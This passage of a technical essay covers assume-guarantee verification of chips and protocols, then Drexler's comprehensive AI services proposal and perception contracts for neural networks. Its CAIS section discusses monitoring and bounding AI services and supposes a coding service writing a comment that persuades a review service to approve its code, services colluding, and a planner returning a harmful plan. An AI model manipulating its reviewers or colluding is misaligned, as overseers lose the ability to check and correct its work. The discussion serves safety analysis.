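Both checks fail on the slave and on the master. Any proof of the two properties by this rule must include one of these checks or a version with weaker assumptions, so the rule cannot lead anyone to miss the deadlock. The corresponding checks of M succeed on the master because the read answer that B2 must wait for began before B2 arrived.

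A check can fail even when the design is correct. Namjoshi and Trefler describe two blocks that pass four tokens around in a circle. Each block has a left and a right bit, and all four bits start at 1 and stay at 1. However, the rule cannot prove this for the left bits alone, because each left bit takes its next value from the other block's right bit, and the proof has no information about the right bits. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds the same property for the right bits.

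### Replacing "eventually" with a time limit

Engineers can avoid the problem by replacing "eventually" with "within n ticks", which turns M and S into safety properties. Agarwal and colleagues gave both blocks a limit of 8 ticks. The check on the master passed, but the check on the slave failed because the master had not accepted B2 in time. Raising the slave's limit to 12 made its check pass, but the master's check then failed because the master was waiting for the slave.

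| Limit for the master | Limit for the slave | Check on the master | Check on the slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 or less | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 10 or 11 | Fail | Fail |
| 8 | 12 or more | Fail | Pass |

Other limits for the master gave similar results. The master can meet its limit only if the slave's limit is short enough, but the slave can meet its limit only if that limit is long enough. No pair of limits satisfies both conditions, so even an engineer who knows nothing about circular reasoning will see a failed check.

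Time limits also catch long delays that liveness properties allow. YosysHQ almost always recommends them over liveness properties, and gives the example of a design that is stuck until a 64-bit counter overflows. A liveness property holds because the design eventually continues, but at a billion ticks per second that would take almost 600 years. The disadvantage of a time limit is that someone has to choose it. If it is too short, the tool reports slow but correct behaviour as a failure. Longer limits make the proof harder, according to YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*. The document also cites Arm's recommendation to check that *ready* follows *valid* within a maximum number of ticks.

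### A property that is always true

A change in the SystemVerilog language created another way to miss a deadlock. Before 2009, engineers could write "if a is true, b is eventually true" like this:

```
a |-> ##[0:$] b
```

Under the 2009 standard, this line is true of every design, even one in which a and b are unrelated inputs. The new standard distinguishes between weak and strong properties, and this line is weak. A weak property fails only if some finite run rules it out, but b could still become true after any finite run. The strong form, `a |-> s_eventually b`, does express liveness. Agarwal and colleagues were surprised by the change and considered it very dangerous, because the tools typically accepted the old line without a warning.

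The 2017 standard also treats a sequence in an assertion or an assumption as weak unless the engineer marks it as strong. Tools have taken time to implement this distinction. One open-source checker began to record it only in April 2025, in a change by the developer kroening (2025), *SVA*. According to Rich's *What's Next for SystemVerilog in the Upcoming IEEE 1800 standard*, vendors clarified parts of the language in their own ways in the years after 2017, which left users unsure how to interpret some code. The 2023 revision was meant to fix many of these problems, and Siemens' *Get your free copy of the IEEE 1800-2023 SystemVerilog LRM* (2024) announced that anyone could download it for free.

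Engineers no longer have to write all such properties by hand. *AutoSVA* (2021) describes a tool that generates safety and liveness properties for a block's interface from short annotations in the RTL. This avoids syntax errors, but if the proofs for two neighbouring blocks each assume the other block's generated liveness properties, they can be circular like those for the AXI4 system.

### Before trusting a combined proof

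Several of these problems are easy to test for:

- Run the buffer example with the tool and settings used for the real proof. If the tool reports B_no_underflow as proved, it is discarding dead ends.
- Disconnect the logic that should guarantee a property and run the check again. If the property still passes, as it would for the wire f, the assumptions alone imply it.
- For each liveness property, list the liveness properties that its proof assumes, then the ones that their proofs assume, and so on. If the list comes back to the original property, the proof needs time limits, McMillan's rule or an extra check like that of Amla and colleagues.

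Engineers also have to make sure that every assumption in the final run has a matching proof. They often add temporary assumptions to get started and can easily leave one in by accident. An article in Semiconductor Engineering recommends requiring engineers to write every property as an assertion and use an explicit option to turn selected ones into assumptions for a particular run. The same properties can then run as checkers in simulations of the whole system, as Intel's did. Such a checker would flag B's false *pop* if a simulation happened to reach it.

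Simulation helps less with deadlocks between blocks. Chatterjee, Parsons and Dhodhi of Nvidia report in *Mechanism to Generate FIFO VC Dependency Graph* that these deadlocks often escape every check before manufacture, including emulation, which uses special hardware to run the design much faster than a simulator can. If software cannot work around the deadlock, manufacturing a corrected chip can cost millions of dollars. Their method generates a graph of which queues depend on which others. The AXI4 deadlock would appear in such a graph as a cycle between two queues.

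Another approach is to check a simplified model of the whole system for deadlock, which avoids combining separate liveness proofs. Parikh and Narayana propose this at Intel in *Deadlock Free Design Assurance Using Architectural Formal Verification*, and *Architectural Formal Verification of System Level Deadlocks* applies it to an industrial design. The result applies to the real chip only if the RTL of each block behaves as the model does. For example, a model of the AXI4 system that gave each block separate queues would have no deadlock.

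Designers can also prevent such cycles by restricting the design itself. AMD's *Cyclic Dependency Avoidance* (2025) explains that a switch connecting several AXI masters and slaves could deadlock if requests were outstanding at several slaves at once. The switch therefore allows each stream of requests from a master to have outstanding reads at only one slave at a time, and likewise for writes. This leaves masters less freedom to overlap requests.

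## Computing assumptions automatically, and whether splitting a system saves work

Checking a design in parts carries a risk of combining the proofs unsoundly, but the main burden, as in the Tomasulo, VGI and Intel proofs, is writing the assumptions by hand. An assumption has to be strong enough for one block's proof and weak enough for the neighbouring block to satisfy, and a later change to the design can undo the work.

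In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu published a method that computes the assumption instead. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes the method in full, with later improvements. The method works for safety properties of finite-state systems.

### The weakest assumption

Take a component M₁, a property P and the signals that M₁ shares with its surroundings. The weakest assumption, A_w, is the one for which the following holds for every possible neighbour M₂:

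M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P if and only if M₂ satisfies A_w

A_w allows every sequence of signals that M₁ can tolerate and forbids all others. A stronger assumption would reject some harmless neighbours, and a weaker one would accept some that cause harm. A_w does not depend on any particular neighbour, so an engineer can also use it to judge a replacement for M₂.

A_w may be very large, so the method avoids building it directly. It relies instead on a model checker, which can easily test whether A_w allows a given sequence t. The checker runs M₁ with a neighbour that can perform only t and looks for a violation of P. If it finds none, A_w allows t.

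### How the algorithm finds an assumption

L* is an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It reconstructs an unknown automaton (a finite state machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others) by asking two kinds of question. One is whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. The other is whether a proposed automaton is the right one, and if it is not, L* must receive a sequence on which the two differ. Here the unknown automaton is A_w, and a model checker supplies the answers:

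1. L* asks about some short sequences and proposes the smallest automaton A that fits the answers.
2. The model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A. If not, A is too weak, and L* receives a sequence that A should have forbidden.
3. If that test succeeds, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, both premises of the basic rule hold, and P is proved.
4. If M₂ fails, it has a run that A forbids. The model checker tries this run on M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the system has a real bug. Otherwise A is too strong, and L* receives the run as a sequence that A should have allowed.

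Păsăreanu and colleagues show this with the sender and receiver from the first section. The sender repeats *in*, *send*, *ack*, the receiver repeats *send*, *out*, *ack*, and P requires *in* and *out* to alternate, starting with *in*. The assumption is about the receiver's three signals, *send*, *out* and *ack*.

In **round 1**, L* queries each signal by itself. A_w forbids *out*, because an item could come out before any has gone in. It allows *send*, and it allows *ack* because the sender cannot take part in an *ack* before it has sent something, so nothing happens. These answers fit a one-state automaton that always allows *send* and *ack* and never allows *out*. The check on the sender fails with the run *in*, *send*, *ack*, *in*, in which two items enter and none leaves. L* receives *send*, *ack*, the part of this run that the assumption covers.

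**Round 2.** An *ack* is harmless at the start but not after a *send*, so these must be different states. L* now asks about each sequence twice, by itself and with *ack* added:

| Sequence | Allowed? | Allowed with *ack* added? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes |
| *ack* | Yes | Yes |
| *send* | Yes | No |
| *out* | No | No |
| *send*, *out* | Yes | Yes |
| *send*, *send* | Yes | Yes |

L* treats sequences with the same answers as the same state. This gives two states, leaving aside the forbidden sequences. In the first, *ack* is allowed, *out* is forbidden, and *send* leads to the second. In the second, *ack* is forbidden, and *out* leads back to the first. Both checks pass, so the proof is complete. The result is essentially the assumption a person would write, except that a second *send* in a row also leads back to the first state. The real sender never performs *send* twice in a row.

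The oddity matters if an engineer installs a different receiver that can accept several *send* signals before delivering an item. Rounds 1 and 2 go as before until the check on the receiver, which fails with the run *send*, *send*, *out*. The sender cannot perform this run, so there is no bug and the assumption is too strong.

In **round 3**, L* also tests what happens when *out* is added. This reveals a third state, from which anything is allowed, for sequences that the sender cannot perform. But the new automaton enters this state after every *ack* that does not directly follow a *send*, including the normal *ack* after a delivery. It therefore allows *in*, *send*, *out*, *ack*, *out*, and the check on the sender fails.

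In round 4, L* separates the state after a delivery from the state at the start. The automaton now has four states and is the weakest assumption, and both checks pass.

The method always finishes, because each proposal has more states than the one before and none has more than A_w. If A_w has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The number of sequences it asks about grows roughly with the number of signals times n². The method can also stop early, as it did with the original receiver, for which a two-state assumption was enough.

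### Leaving out signals

An assumption can often be much smaller if it ignores some of the signals. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a server that lets two clients take turns using a resource. Each client can request the resource, receive a grant or a denial, and cancel when it has finished, which makes eight signals. An assumption about all eight has eight states. One about only the grants and cancellations has three, and it is enough to prove that the clients never use the resource at the same time.

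Leaving out too much causes false alarms. If the assumption also ignores the second client's cancellations, both clients appear to have the resource even in a run where the second finishes before the first starts. The improved method therefore begins with the signals the property mentions. When it finds a violation, it checks the run again with every signal included. If the violation disappears, the method adds some of the missing signals and starts again.

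The group tried this on a model of software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources and the rover must not drive and communicate at the same time:

| Users | Time in parts | Time for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 91.8 s | Out of memory |

Splitting did better than checking the whole system only at the largest size. The same comparison included 11 other cases, from a petrol-station model and a user-interface system called Chiron. Checking the whole system was faster in all 11, though splitting used less memory in several. The researchers chose properties of these two systems because they were hard for the method, so the results are probably worse than the method's average.

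### Does splitting help at all?

Ten modules can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and nobody could try hundreds of splits while people had to write the assumptions by hand. Computing the assumptions made a systematic test possible. In 2006, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every two-way split of each system in a set, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of a repeated part, such as customers at the petrol station.

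Compared with checking the whole system, splitting it increased the largest size that could be verified in only a few cases, and then by only a few sizes. The researchers wrote that this preliminary result raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning. The extended study, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), reached the same conclusion. Hostility to the approach does not explain the result, because Cobleigh had helped to invent the method under test. His doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* (2007), contains both the algorithm and the discouraging evaluation.

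Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 2006 results more favourably. They report that for most of the 13 properties of the petrol station and Chiron, splitting did better than checking the whole system and used assumptions of just one state. Both accounts can be true, since a method can save work at one system size and still be unable to check a much larger system.

The size of the assumption explains much of the difference between good and bad cases. In the 2008 experiments by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the largest assumption for one property of Chiron grew from 9 states to 111 as the number of drawing modules rose from two to five. Leaving signals out of the assumption barely helped for that property. For another property, the assumption grew from 9 states to 122 when it covered all the signals, but stayed at 3 when it covered only the relevant ones. Covering only the relevant signals reduced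 the time at the largest size from 247 seconds to 18.

A different proof rule, which gives each component its own assumption, can also help. Each component must satisfy P under its assumption, and a final check must show that any run that breaks every assumption still satisfies P. The rule is sound because a run of the system that violated P would have to break every assumption, and the final check rules out such a run. With Chiron divided into all its modules, the basic rule failed to prove the second property within half an hour for three or more drawing modules. The rule with separate assumptions took 9 seconds for three and 58 seconds for five, but checking the whole system with five took 1.5 seconds.

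### Assumptions stored as formulas

FLAVERS and LTSA differ from typical hardware tools. The parts of a chip exchange many signals at every clock tick, and 25 one-bit signals have 2²⁵, or over 33 million, combinations per tick. L* would have to process each combination separately. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* (2006), avoid this by storing the assumption and the record of answers as binary decision diagrams. Their program also chooses how to split the system, by linking each variable to all the variables that depend on it and looking for groups of similar size with few links between them.

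They compared this program with NuSMV, a model checker that also uses decision diagrams but checks the whole system. Splitting was better on 10 of 14 examples and much worse on the other four. These are some of the results:

| Example | Time in parts | Time for the whole system | States in each assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | 0.7 s | Over 2 hours | 2 |
| msi2 | 1.8 s | 3,324 s | 2 |
| robot1 | 283 s | 654 s | 3 and 2 |
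| syncarb4 | 332 s | 0.1 s | 131 |

The program won when it found tiny assumptions. Four of its ten wins were on artificial examples that Nam and Alur knew to have small assumptions, so the score overstates how often the program finds them. On two other examples, the program did not finish within two hours, while NuSMV took 20 minutes on one and 81 minutes on the other.

Part of the trouble is that L* works towards the weakest assumption, which can be exponentially larger than the component, even though a much smaller assumption may be enough for the proof. Nam and Alur therefore added a shortcut for when an assumption is too weak: the program first tries deleting the step that leads to the violation, and adds states only if that fails. Msi2 and two related examples needed too many states to finish without the shortcut, but only two states per assumption with it.

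In *Symbolic Assume-Guarantee Reasoning through BDD Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2014) argued that the 2008 study's observations no longer applied, because the algorithms had since improved and the study had used tools that list states one by one. Their method represents the assumption by two formulas, one for its initial states and one for its steps. A symbolic model checker finds many false counterexamples at once, so the method corrects the assumption for all of them before it repeats the computationally intensive check.

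This method proved or refuted three properties of a Rubik's cube in five to nine minutes each, while NuSMV finished none of them within the limits of two hours and 4 GB of memory. On a control system for moving stage gates at a Buddhist palace in China, the method was 26% faster than NuSMV on average and used 62% less memory, but NuSMV needed only about a second for each property.

Two of the examples can be enlarged one step at a time, which makes them the fairest comparison with the 2008 study. In one, philosophers around a table share forks. Splitting was five times faster than NuSMV for six philosophers and could handle seven, while NuSMV stopped at six. In the other, a group of cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. Splitting was slightly slower for nine, ten and eleven cryptographers, but it could handle twelve and NuSMV could not. The method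 of He and colleagues therefore improved on the earlier ones, but in both examples splitting still handled systems only about one size larger than NuSMV could, much as the 2008 study had found.

### Choosing where to split

He and colleagues found their splits by trial and error and called the choice of split an important open problem. Nam and Alur's results show that this choice can greatly affect running time. Their program took 1,526 seconds with simple4 divided into two parts, 1.8 seconds with three and 0.7 with four. But with robot1 it took 283 seconds for two parts and did not finish for three or four.

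In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2009), Zhu, He and colleagues tried to keep closely related variables together when splitting a system. They used an algorithm that finds items that often occur together in a set of records. Here each record contains a variable and the variables that determine its next value. On the peterson example, checking with Nam and Alur's split took 114 seconds, four times as long as checking the whole system. With the new split, it took 0.65 seconds. On the guidance example, Nam and Alur's split took 4 seconds and the new one took 20, slightly longer than checking the whole system. Zhu and colleagues suggest that most variables in guidance interact with so few others that the algorithm found no useful patterns.

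A more recent approach is to split a system into small pieces and then decide which pieces to put back together. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) illustrates this with two-phase commit, a protocol for databases that store parts of the same transaction. Each database reports when it is prepared to commit (make the changes permanent). A manager tells them all to commit if every one is prepared, and to abort otherwise. The property to prove is that no database commits while another aborts.

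The model checker TLC needed nearly ten minutes and generated over 10 million states to check the protocol with nine databases. With ten, it had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. Checking the protocol in four pieces took 92 seconds for ten databases and never involved more than 261,002 states. This method joins the pieces one at a time and reduces each intermediate result to a smaller machine that looks the same from outside. It does not compute an assumption, and it can stop early if the pieces joined so far prove the property. Regrouping the pieces before the check saves more time. Since trying every grouping would take too long, the program selects a few promising ones and runs them in parallel. Dardik and colleagues describe its performance over a whole set of protocols as competitive with TLC's, which is a weaker claim than this one example might suggest.

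None of these comparisons included IC3, so they leave open how much an automatic split would save an engineer with a current hardware checker.

### Composing invariants

Splitting can also make it easier to find an inductive invariant, the kind of evidence that IC3 looks for. An invariant for a whole system has to remain true after every step any part can take. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give each part a contract and look for a local invariant that proves it, which only has to remain true after that part's own steps. If every part has one, the local invariants together form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

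They use a simplified two-phase commit as an example, in which a database that is not yet prepared may also abort by itself. The databases alone cannot guarantee agreement, since nothing stops their surroundings from telling one to commit and another to abort. Two assumptions about the manager are enough:

- It never issues both a commit and an abort.
- It issues no commit until every database has reported that it is prepared.

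If a database aborts on the manager's order, the first assumption rules out any commit. If it aborts on its own, it never reported that it was prepared, so the second assumption rules out any commit. The manager satisfies both assumptions because it records its decision and keeps a list of prepared databases. Proving this requires no information about the databases' states.

Dardik and Kang applied the method to two-phase commit and to a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of its data consistent. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for the second protocol. Dardik and Kang found one semi-automatically, with some help from a person. In both cases they found evidence that looking for local invariants can be more efficient than looking for a global one. Both examples are protocols, but the idea applies to any system, including a circuit, that can be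 described by its initial states and its steps.

### Proofs written by language models

L* can safely start with a wrong assumption because the model checker tests both premises before the proof relies on that assumption. For the same reason, engineers can let a language model choose the split and write the assumptions, the lemmas or even the whole proof. Agentic-IC3 already uses a language model this way for invariants. If a sound program checks each step, nobody has to read the proof to trust it, so its length matters much less. The work that took the VGI group months could then require mostly computing time.

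The property P has no such check, because every method in this section takes it as given. L* derives the assumption from P, so a mistake in P carries over into the assumption. In the sender and receiver example, P requires only that *in* and *out* alternate. A receiver that delivered the wrong item every time would pass both checks, whether a person, L* or a language model had supplied the assumption. Proofs that took less work would also have missed the Core i7 bugs that came from incorrect specifications. Someone also has to decide what to assume about inputs from outside the system, because there is no component design there for a model checker to examine.

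## Drexler's proposal: general AI made of many bounded services

Each contract applies to a part of a system, and a single all-purpose AI agent might have no parts that a person could identify. The collection of services that Eric Drexler proposes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) would have such parts. He calls them comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, because together they could perform any task. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when many AI safety researchers were worried about a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

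### What a service is

A service performs a task for a client, either a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. Discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a version in another language, and is then finished. A good translator may need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, so the limits apply to the task, not to the system's knowledge. Some services are also agents. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) gives the example of self-driving cars, which plan and act but have a limited job.

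No fixed set of services covers every task, so the collection has to include the service of developing new ones. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a region like a tile. A gap between tiles represents a service nobody has developed yet. A program could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest service.

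Broad services use narrower ones. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech recognition. Drexler compares this to a company, where chemists and accountants learn their jobs separately and managers coordinate them without mastering either job. He takes his design principles from software engineering, which defines each part's function and interface separately from how the part works inside.

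### Automated development and human oversight

AI development also consists of tasks, such as interpreting a request, proposing a design, building it, testing it and monitoring it in use. As services take over these tasks, they produce better components, which improve the development services. AI could therefore improve very quickly without any system modifying itself. Each released version can be fixed software that developers test before release and later replace.

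Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved. Participation means carrying out a step of the work, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that someone can intervene. He argues that in basic research, guidance and monitoring can happen outside the development loop and need not delay it. Applications that act on the world need much more human involvement, but he regards this as part of the task, since the client's wishes define a good result.

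### Checking parts that nobody understands

Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque and may remain so. Most of the controls he suggests therefore work from outside a component:

- Developers can limit the information that a component receives. It cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages.
- They can limit its memory and computing time.
- They can watch which other services it calls. A system that organises food production has good reason to call services for food preparation, but a call to one that can synthesise neurotoxins should raise an alarm.
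- They can test each component separately and reuse the ones that have proved reliable.
- They can have several different systems propose solutions and others criticise them. Drexler thinks such systems are unlikely to collude if they are numerous and diverse and keep no memory of earlier rounds.

Drexler argues that a system can stick closely to its task without a formal specification, and he does not propose proving contracts about services. For example, nobody has formally defined what it means to translate a sentence, and developers convey the task through training data and performance measures. He mentions proof only in passing, as when he refers to an operating system with mathematically proven security guarantees. The comparison between services and the blocks of a chip is therefore an inference from his proposal, not part of it.

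The comparison has a good case behind it. A narrow task should need only a short contract. According to *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the proposal, services interact through clearly defined channels, and an engineer could attach a contract to each channel as chip designers attach monitors to wires. If a released version never changes, clients use the same version that developers tested. Developers could also replace any service with another that assumes no more and guarantees no less, as refinement allows in a chip.

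Some guarantees hold with certainty even for a neural network that nobody understands. If the surrounding software works correctly and gives a service no network connection, the service cannot send data over the internet, just as a block cannot drive a wire it is not connected to. Similarly, a timer that returns an error after ten minutes guarantees that the client receives a result or an error by then. Chip engineers use the same method when they replace "eventually" with a time limit. Neither guarantee covers the quality of the result.

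### One request, four services

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks for a new feature that lets customers download a list of their past orders. A planning service turns the request into a plan, a coding service writes the code, a testing service runs it, and a review service decides whether it goes live. Their contracts might look like this:

| Service | May assume | Guarantees that a program can check | Guarantees that it cannot check |
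|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An authorised employee made the request | The plan follows a fixed format, lists the files that may change and includes a test for each step | The plan describes what the manager wants |
| Coding | The plan describes what the manager wants | The code compiles and changes only the listed files | The code does what the plan describes and causes no harm |
| Testing | The code compiles | Every test in the plan ran on this exact version of the code, and the report gives the true results | The tests would expose any serious mistake |
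| Review | The test report is true and concerns this exact version | The service approves nothing that failed a test | The service rejects any code that would harm the shop or its customers |

Some assumptions are easy to discharge. Ordinary software can run the tests and label the report with a fingerprint computed from the code, so the review service can rely on the report. The coding service's assumption is harder to discharge because it depends on a guarantee that no program can check. The manager could read the plan and confirm that the guarantee holds, but only for this plan.

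A checker placed after each service can enforce the guarantees in the third column by withholding any output that breaks one. If the checker is correct, the service and checker together satisfy those guarantees whatever the neural network produces. But the checker might withhold every output, so the manager has no guarantee of ever getting the feature.

Suppose the coding service writes a page that reads the customer's number from the web address. Anyone who changes the number in the address can download another customer's orders. The code compiles and changes only the listed files. It also passes the tests, because each test signs in as one customer and asks for that customer's orders. The code meets every guarantee that a program can check, so only the review service might still prevent the leak.

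To make this requirement one that a program can check, the shop could add that a signed-in customer receives only orders with their own number. A tester could then try many pairs of accounts. Since the new code is an ordinary program, a verification tool might even prove the property for all pairs. But someone has to think of the requirement first, as with the specifications for the Core i7.

Even a successful proof would cover only this piece of code, so the shop would need a new proof for each new feature. When Intel proved a multiplier correct, the proof covered every multiplication the circuit would ever perform. The equivalent for the coding service would be a proof that it writes correct code for every plan it might receive, but nobody can state formally what correct code is for a plan written in English.

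### Would separate services be competitive?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and doubted many of its conclusions. He sums up his objection in *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of his reasons is that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He accepts that an advanced AI might contain modules, but argues that if people have to specify or even understand them, the system will lose to one that learns its own internal structure. Shah makes a similar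 argument from the history of deep learning, where training a single network on a whole task has usually beaten hand-designed stages. He expects services to come first, and a single system to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it.

If they are right, the parts of the best systems would have no interfaces that a person could describe. Nobody could then write a contract stating what one part may assume of another, even if contracts were easy to prove.

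Drexler doesn't object to training a whole network on one task, but he doubts the method extends to all tasks at once. In his talk, he asked what reward function would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He also thinks separately trained components can make a system more robust. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving might handle this badly. A component trained on how people behave in many settings would have had many examples of children chasing balls on playgrounds.

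Large language models have weakened this reply. Developers train them mainly to predict text, and from that single objective the models learn chemistry, Greek and much else. In 2023 Drexler revisited his report and conceded that these models show how one system can have broad abilities. He said this significantly weakens his argument that all-purpose agents would be more complex to build than services, though he did not think it settled the matter.

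Ngo also expects that economic pressure will remove people from the system. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's work, the company has no reason to keep them. The separate services may then merge into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

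Drexler's report is more hopeful that senior decision-makers will stay in charge. Drexler expects the need for speed to push companies and armies towards automating fast, tactical decisions, but he sees little such pressure on strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. This seems plausible for a head of state, but less convincing for the thousands of smaller decisions in a process like the shop's, where each human approval takes time and usually changes nothing. By 2023 Drexler thought that someone would probably build general agents, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be safer or more valuable than a well-organised set of services.

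### Planners and their plans

Some service has to coordinate the others, and Ngo suspects this one will be hard to keep bounded. It needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to carry out and monitor long-term plans. If it has its own goals, it can use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would want to build the coordinator from bounded services too, which leads back to the disagreement about whether such a system could compete.

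Even a planner that stops on time can produce a dangerous plan. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety, imagined asking a planning service how to cure cancer. The service might finish within its limits but return a plan that causes human extinction. Shah replied that the harmful steps would then be in the plan, where people could find and fix them more easily than in the service, though he had trouble explaining why he thought so.

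In a contract, then, limits on making a plan are separate from limits on carrying it out. Drexler wants both, since he would also bound a task's purpose, scope of action and permissible side effects. He expects medical research to remain divided among many systems and people, with regulators overseeing experiments and other AI systems looking for flaws in each proposal. He also suggests training models to predict what people would approve of and using them to flag bad plans. Such a model could have warned about the shop's data leak, but its prediction can be wrong, so it is weaker than a guarantee.

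The services that do the checking may also be the hardest to build. Wei Dai asked how to train a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be when there are so few past cases. Shah had no detailed answer. Drexler's proposal includes many such reviewers and critics, and the safety of the whole collection depends on them.

### Narrow assignments without narrow abilities

Many readers took Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, argues that this picture missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. One commenter on the post thought that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified whole.

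Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this was compatible with his proposal, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a particular role. He also predicted that the leading systems would still combine several models.

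At the end of 2026, developers often fill many roles with copies of one general model. In the shop, all four services could be the same model with different instructions, tools and permissions. Each service would then have a narrow assignment but, unlike a circuit that adds numbers, not a narrow ability, because the model could do many other jobs.

In 2019 Drexler expected services with narrow jobs to have narrow abilities. He reasoned that unneeded abilities use computing power, so developers who wanted efficient systems would remove them, and a translation system would never be able to plan a route for a car. But adapting an existing general model is often cheaper than training a narrow one, and the adapted model keeps abilities it doesn't need. The shop's coding service could also write a comment in its code that persuades the review service to approve the code. An adder cannot persuade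 the block that reads its output, so nobody needs to write a clause against that.

Limits on information also become weaker. The shop can still keep real customer records away from the coding service so that the service can't leak them, but it can't withhold information about how hackers break into websites, because the model learned that in training. The contract has to rely on permissions and checks at the boundary for anything that a service could do but should not.

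Replacing one part at a time also becomes harder. If the shop switches to a new version of the model, all four services change at once, and tests of the old ones provide little evidence about the new ones. The copies may also make the same mistakes, which makes one copy less useful for reviewing another's work. Drexler argued in 2023 that developers can make copies differ through further training and different instructions, and need not let them communicate or remember earlier work. Changing the instructions is the easiest of these measures, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. A reviewer that never learned to recognise a particular flaw will probably miss it whatever its instructions are.

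## Vehicles and robots with neural networks inside

Contracts seem easier to apply to vehicles and robots than to services that exchange plans and code. A neural network in a car may do only one thing, such as measure the distance to the car ahead, and ordinary software then decides when to brake.

Even a narrow job can lack a specification. Suppose a car's camera system must detect every pedestrian. To prove that a neural network does this, an engineer would need a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from all other images. Nobody knows how to write such a formula over the millions of numbers that make up an image. If someone did, a program could evaluate it and the car would not need a neural network for this task. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that requirements such as avoiding collisions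 are about objects and how they move, not about pixels.

Aircraft that land by camera have the same problem. A central challenge, according to *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), is the lack of a mathematical model that connects an aircraft's position with the images its network receives. One position can produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the camera. Verification tools can prove simpler facts, such as that small changes to an image leave the network's answer unchanged, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian in every version of an image also passes that check.

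### Starting from what the controller needs

Researchers usually avoid the problem by ignoring the images and stating what the rest of the system needs from the network's output. For example, a braking system may need a distance estimate within 10 centimetres of the true distance. Researchers call such a statement a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to automatic landing and compares these contracts with weakest assumptions, the kind that L* works towards.

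One can also compute the contract, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from a picture of the taxiway how far the aircraft is from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

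In the simplest model, there are three possible positions and three possible directions. The controller turns each of the nine combinations into a command:

| Reported position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| On the line | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of the line | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

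Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right. Only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway, but three different reports from the network produce a left turn. The network could wrongly report that the aircraft is on the line without causing harm, as long as it correctly reported that the aircraft was pointing right. The network's reports therefore don't have to be fully accurate for the system to keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

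An algorithm found all such conditions by working backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. It used only the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, with no images and no network. The resulting assumption had 7 states, while the controller and aircraft together had 99. With 101 possible positions instead of 3, the assumption had 301 states and the controller and aircraft together had 92,709.

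The basic rule also requires a proof that the network satisfies this assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that follows the network's reports and stops the system if a report would break the assumption.

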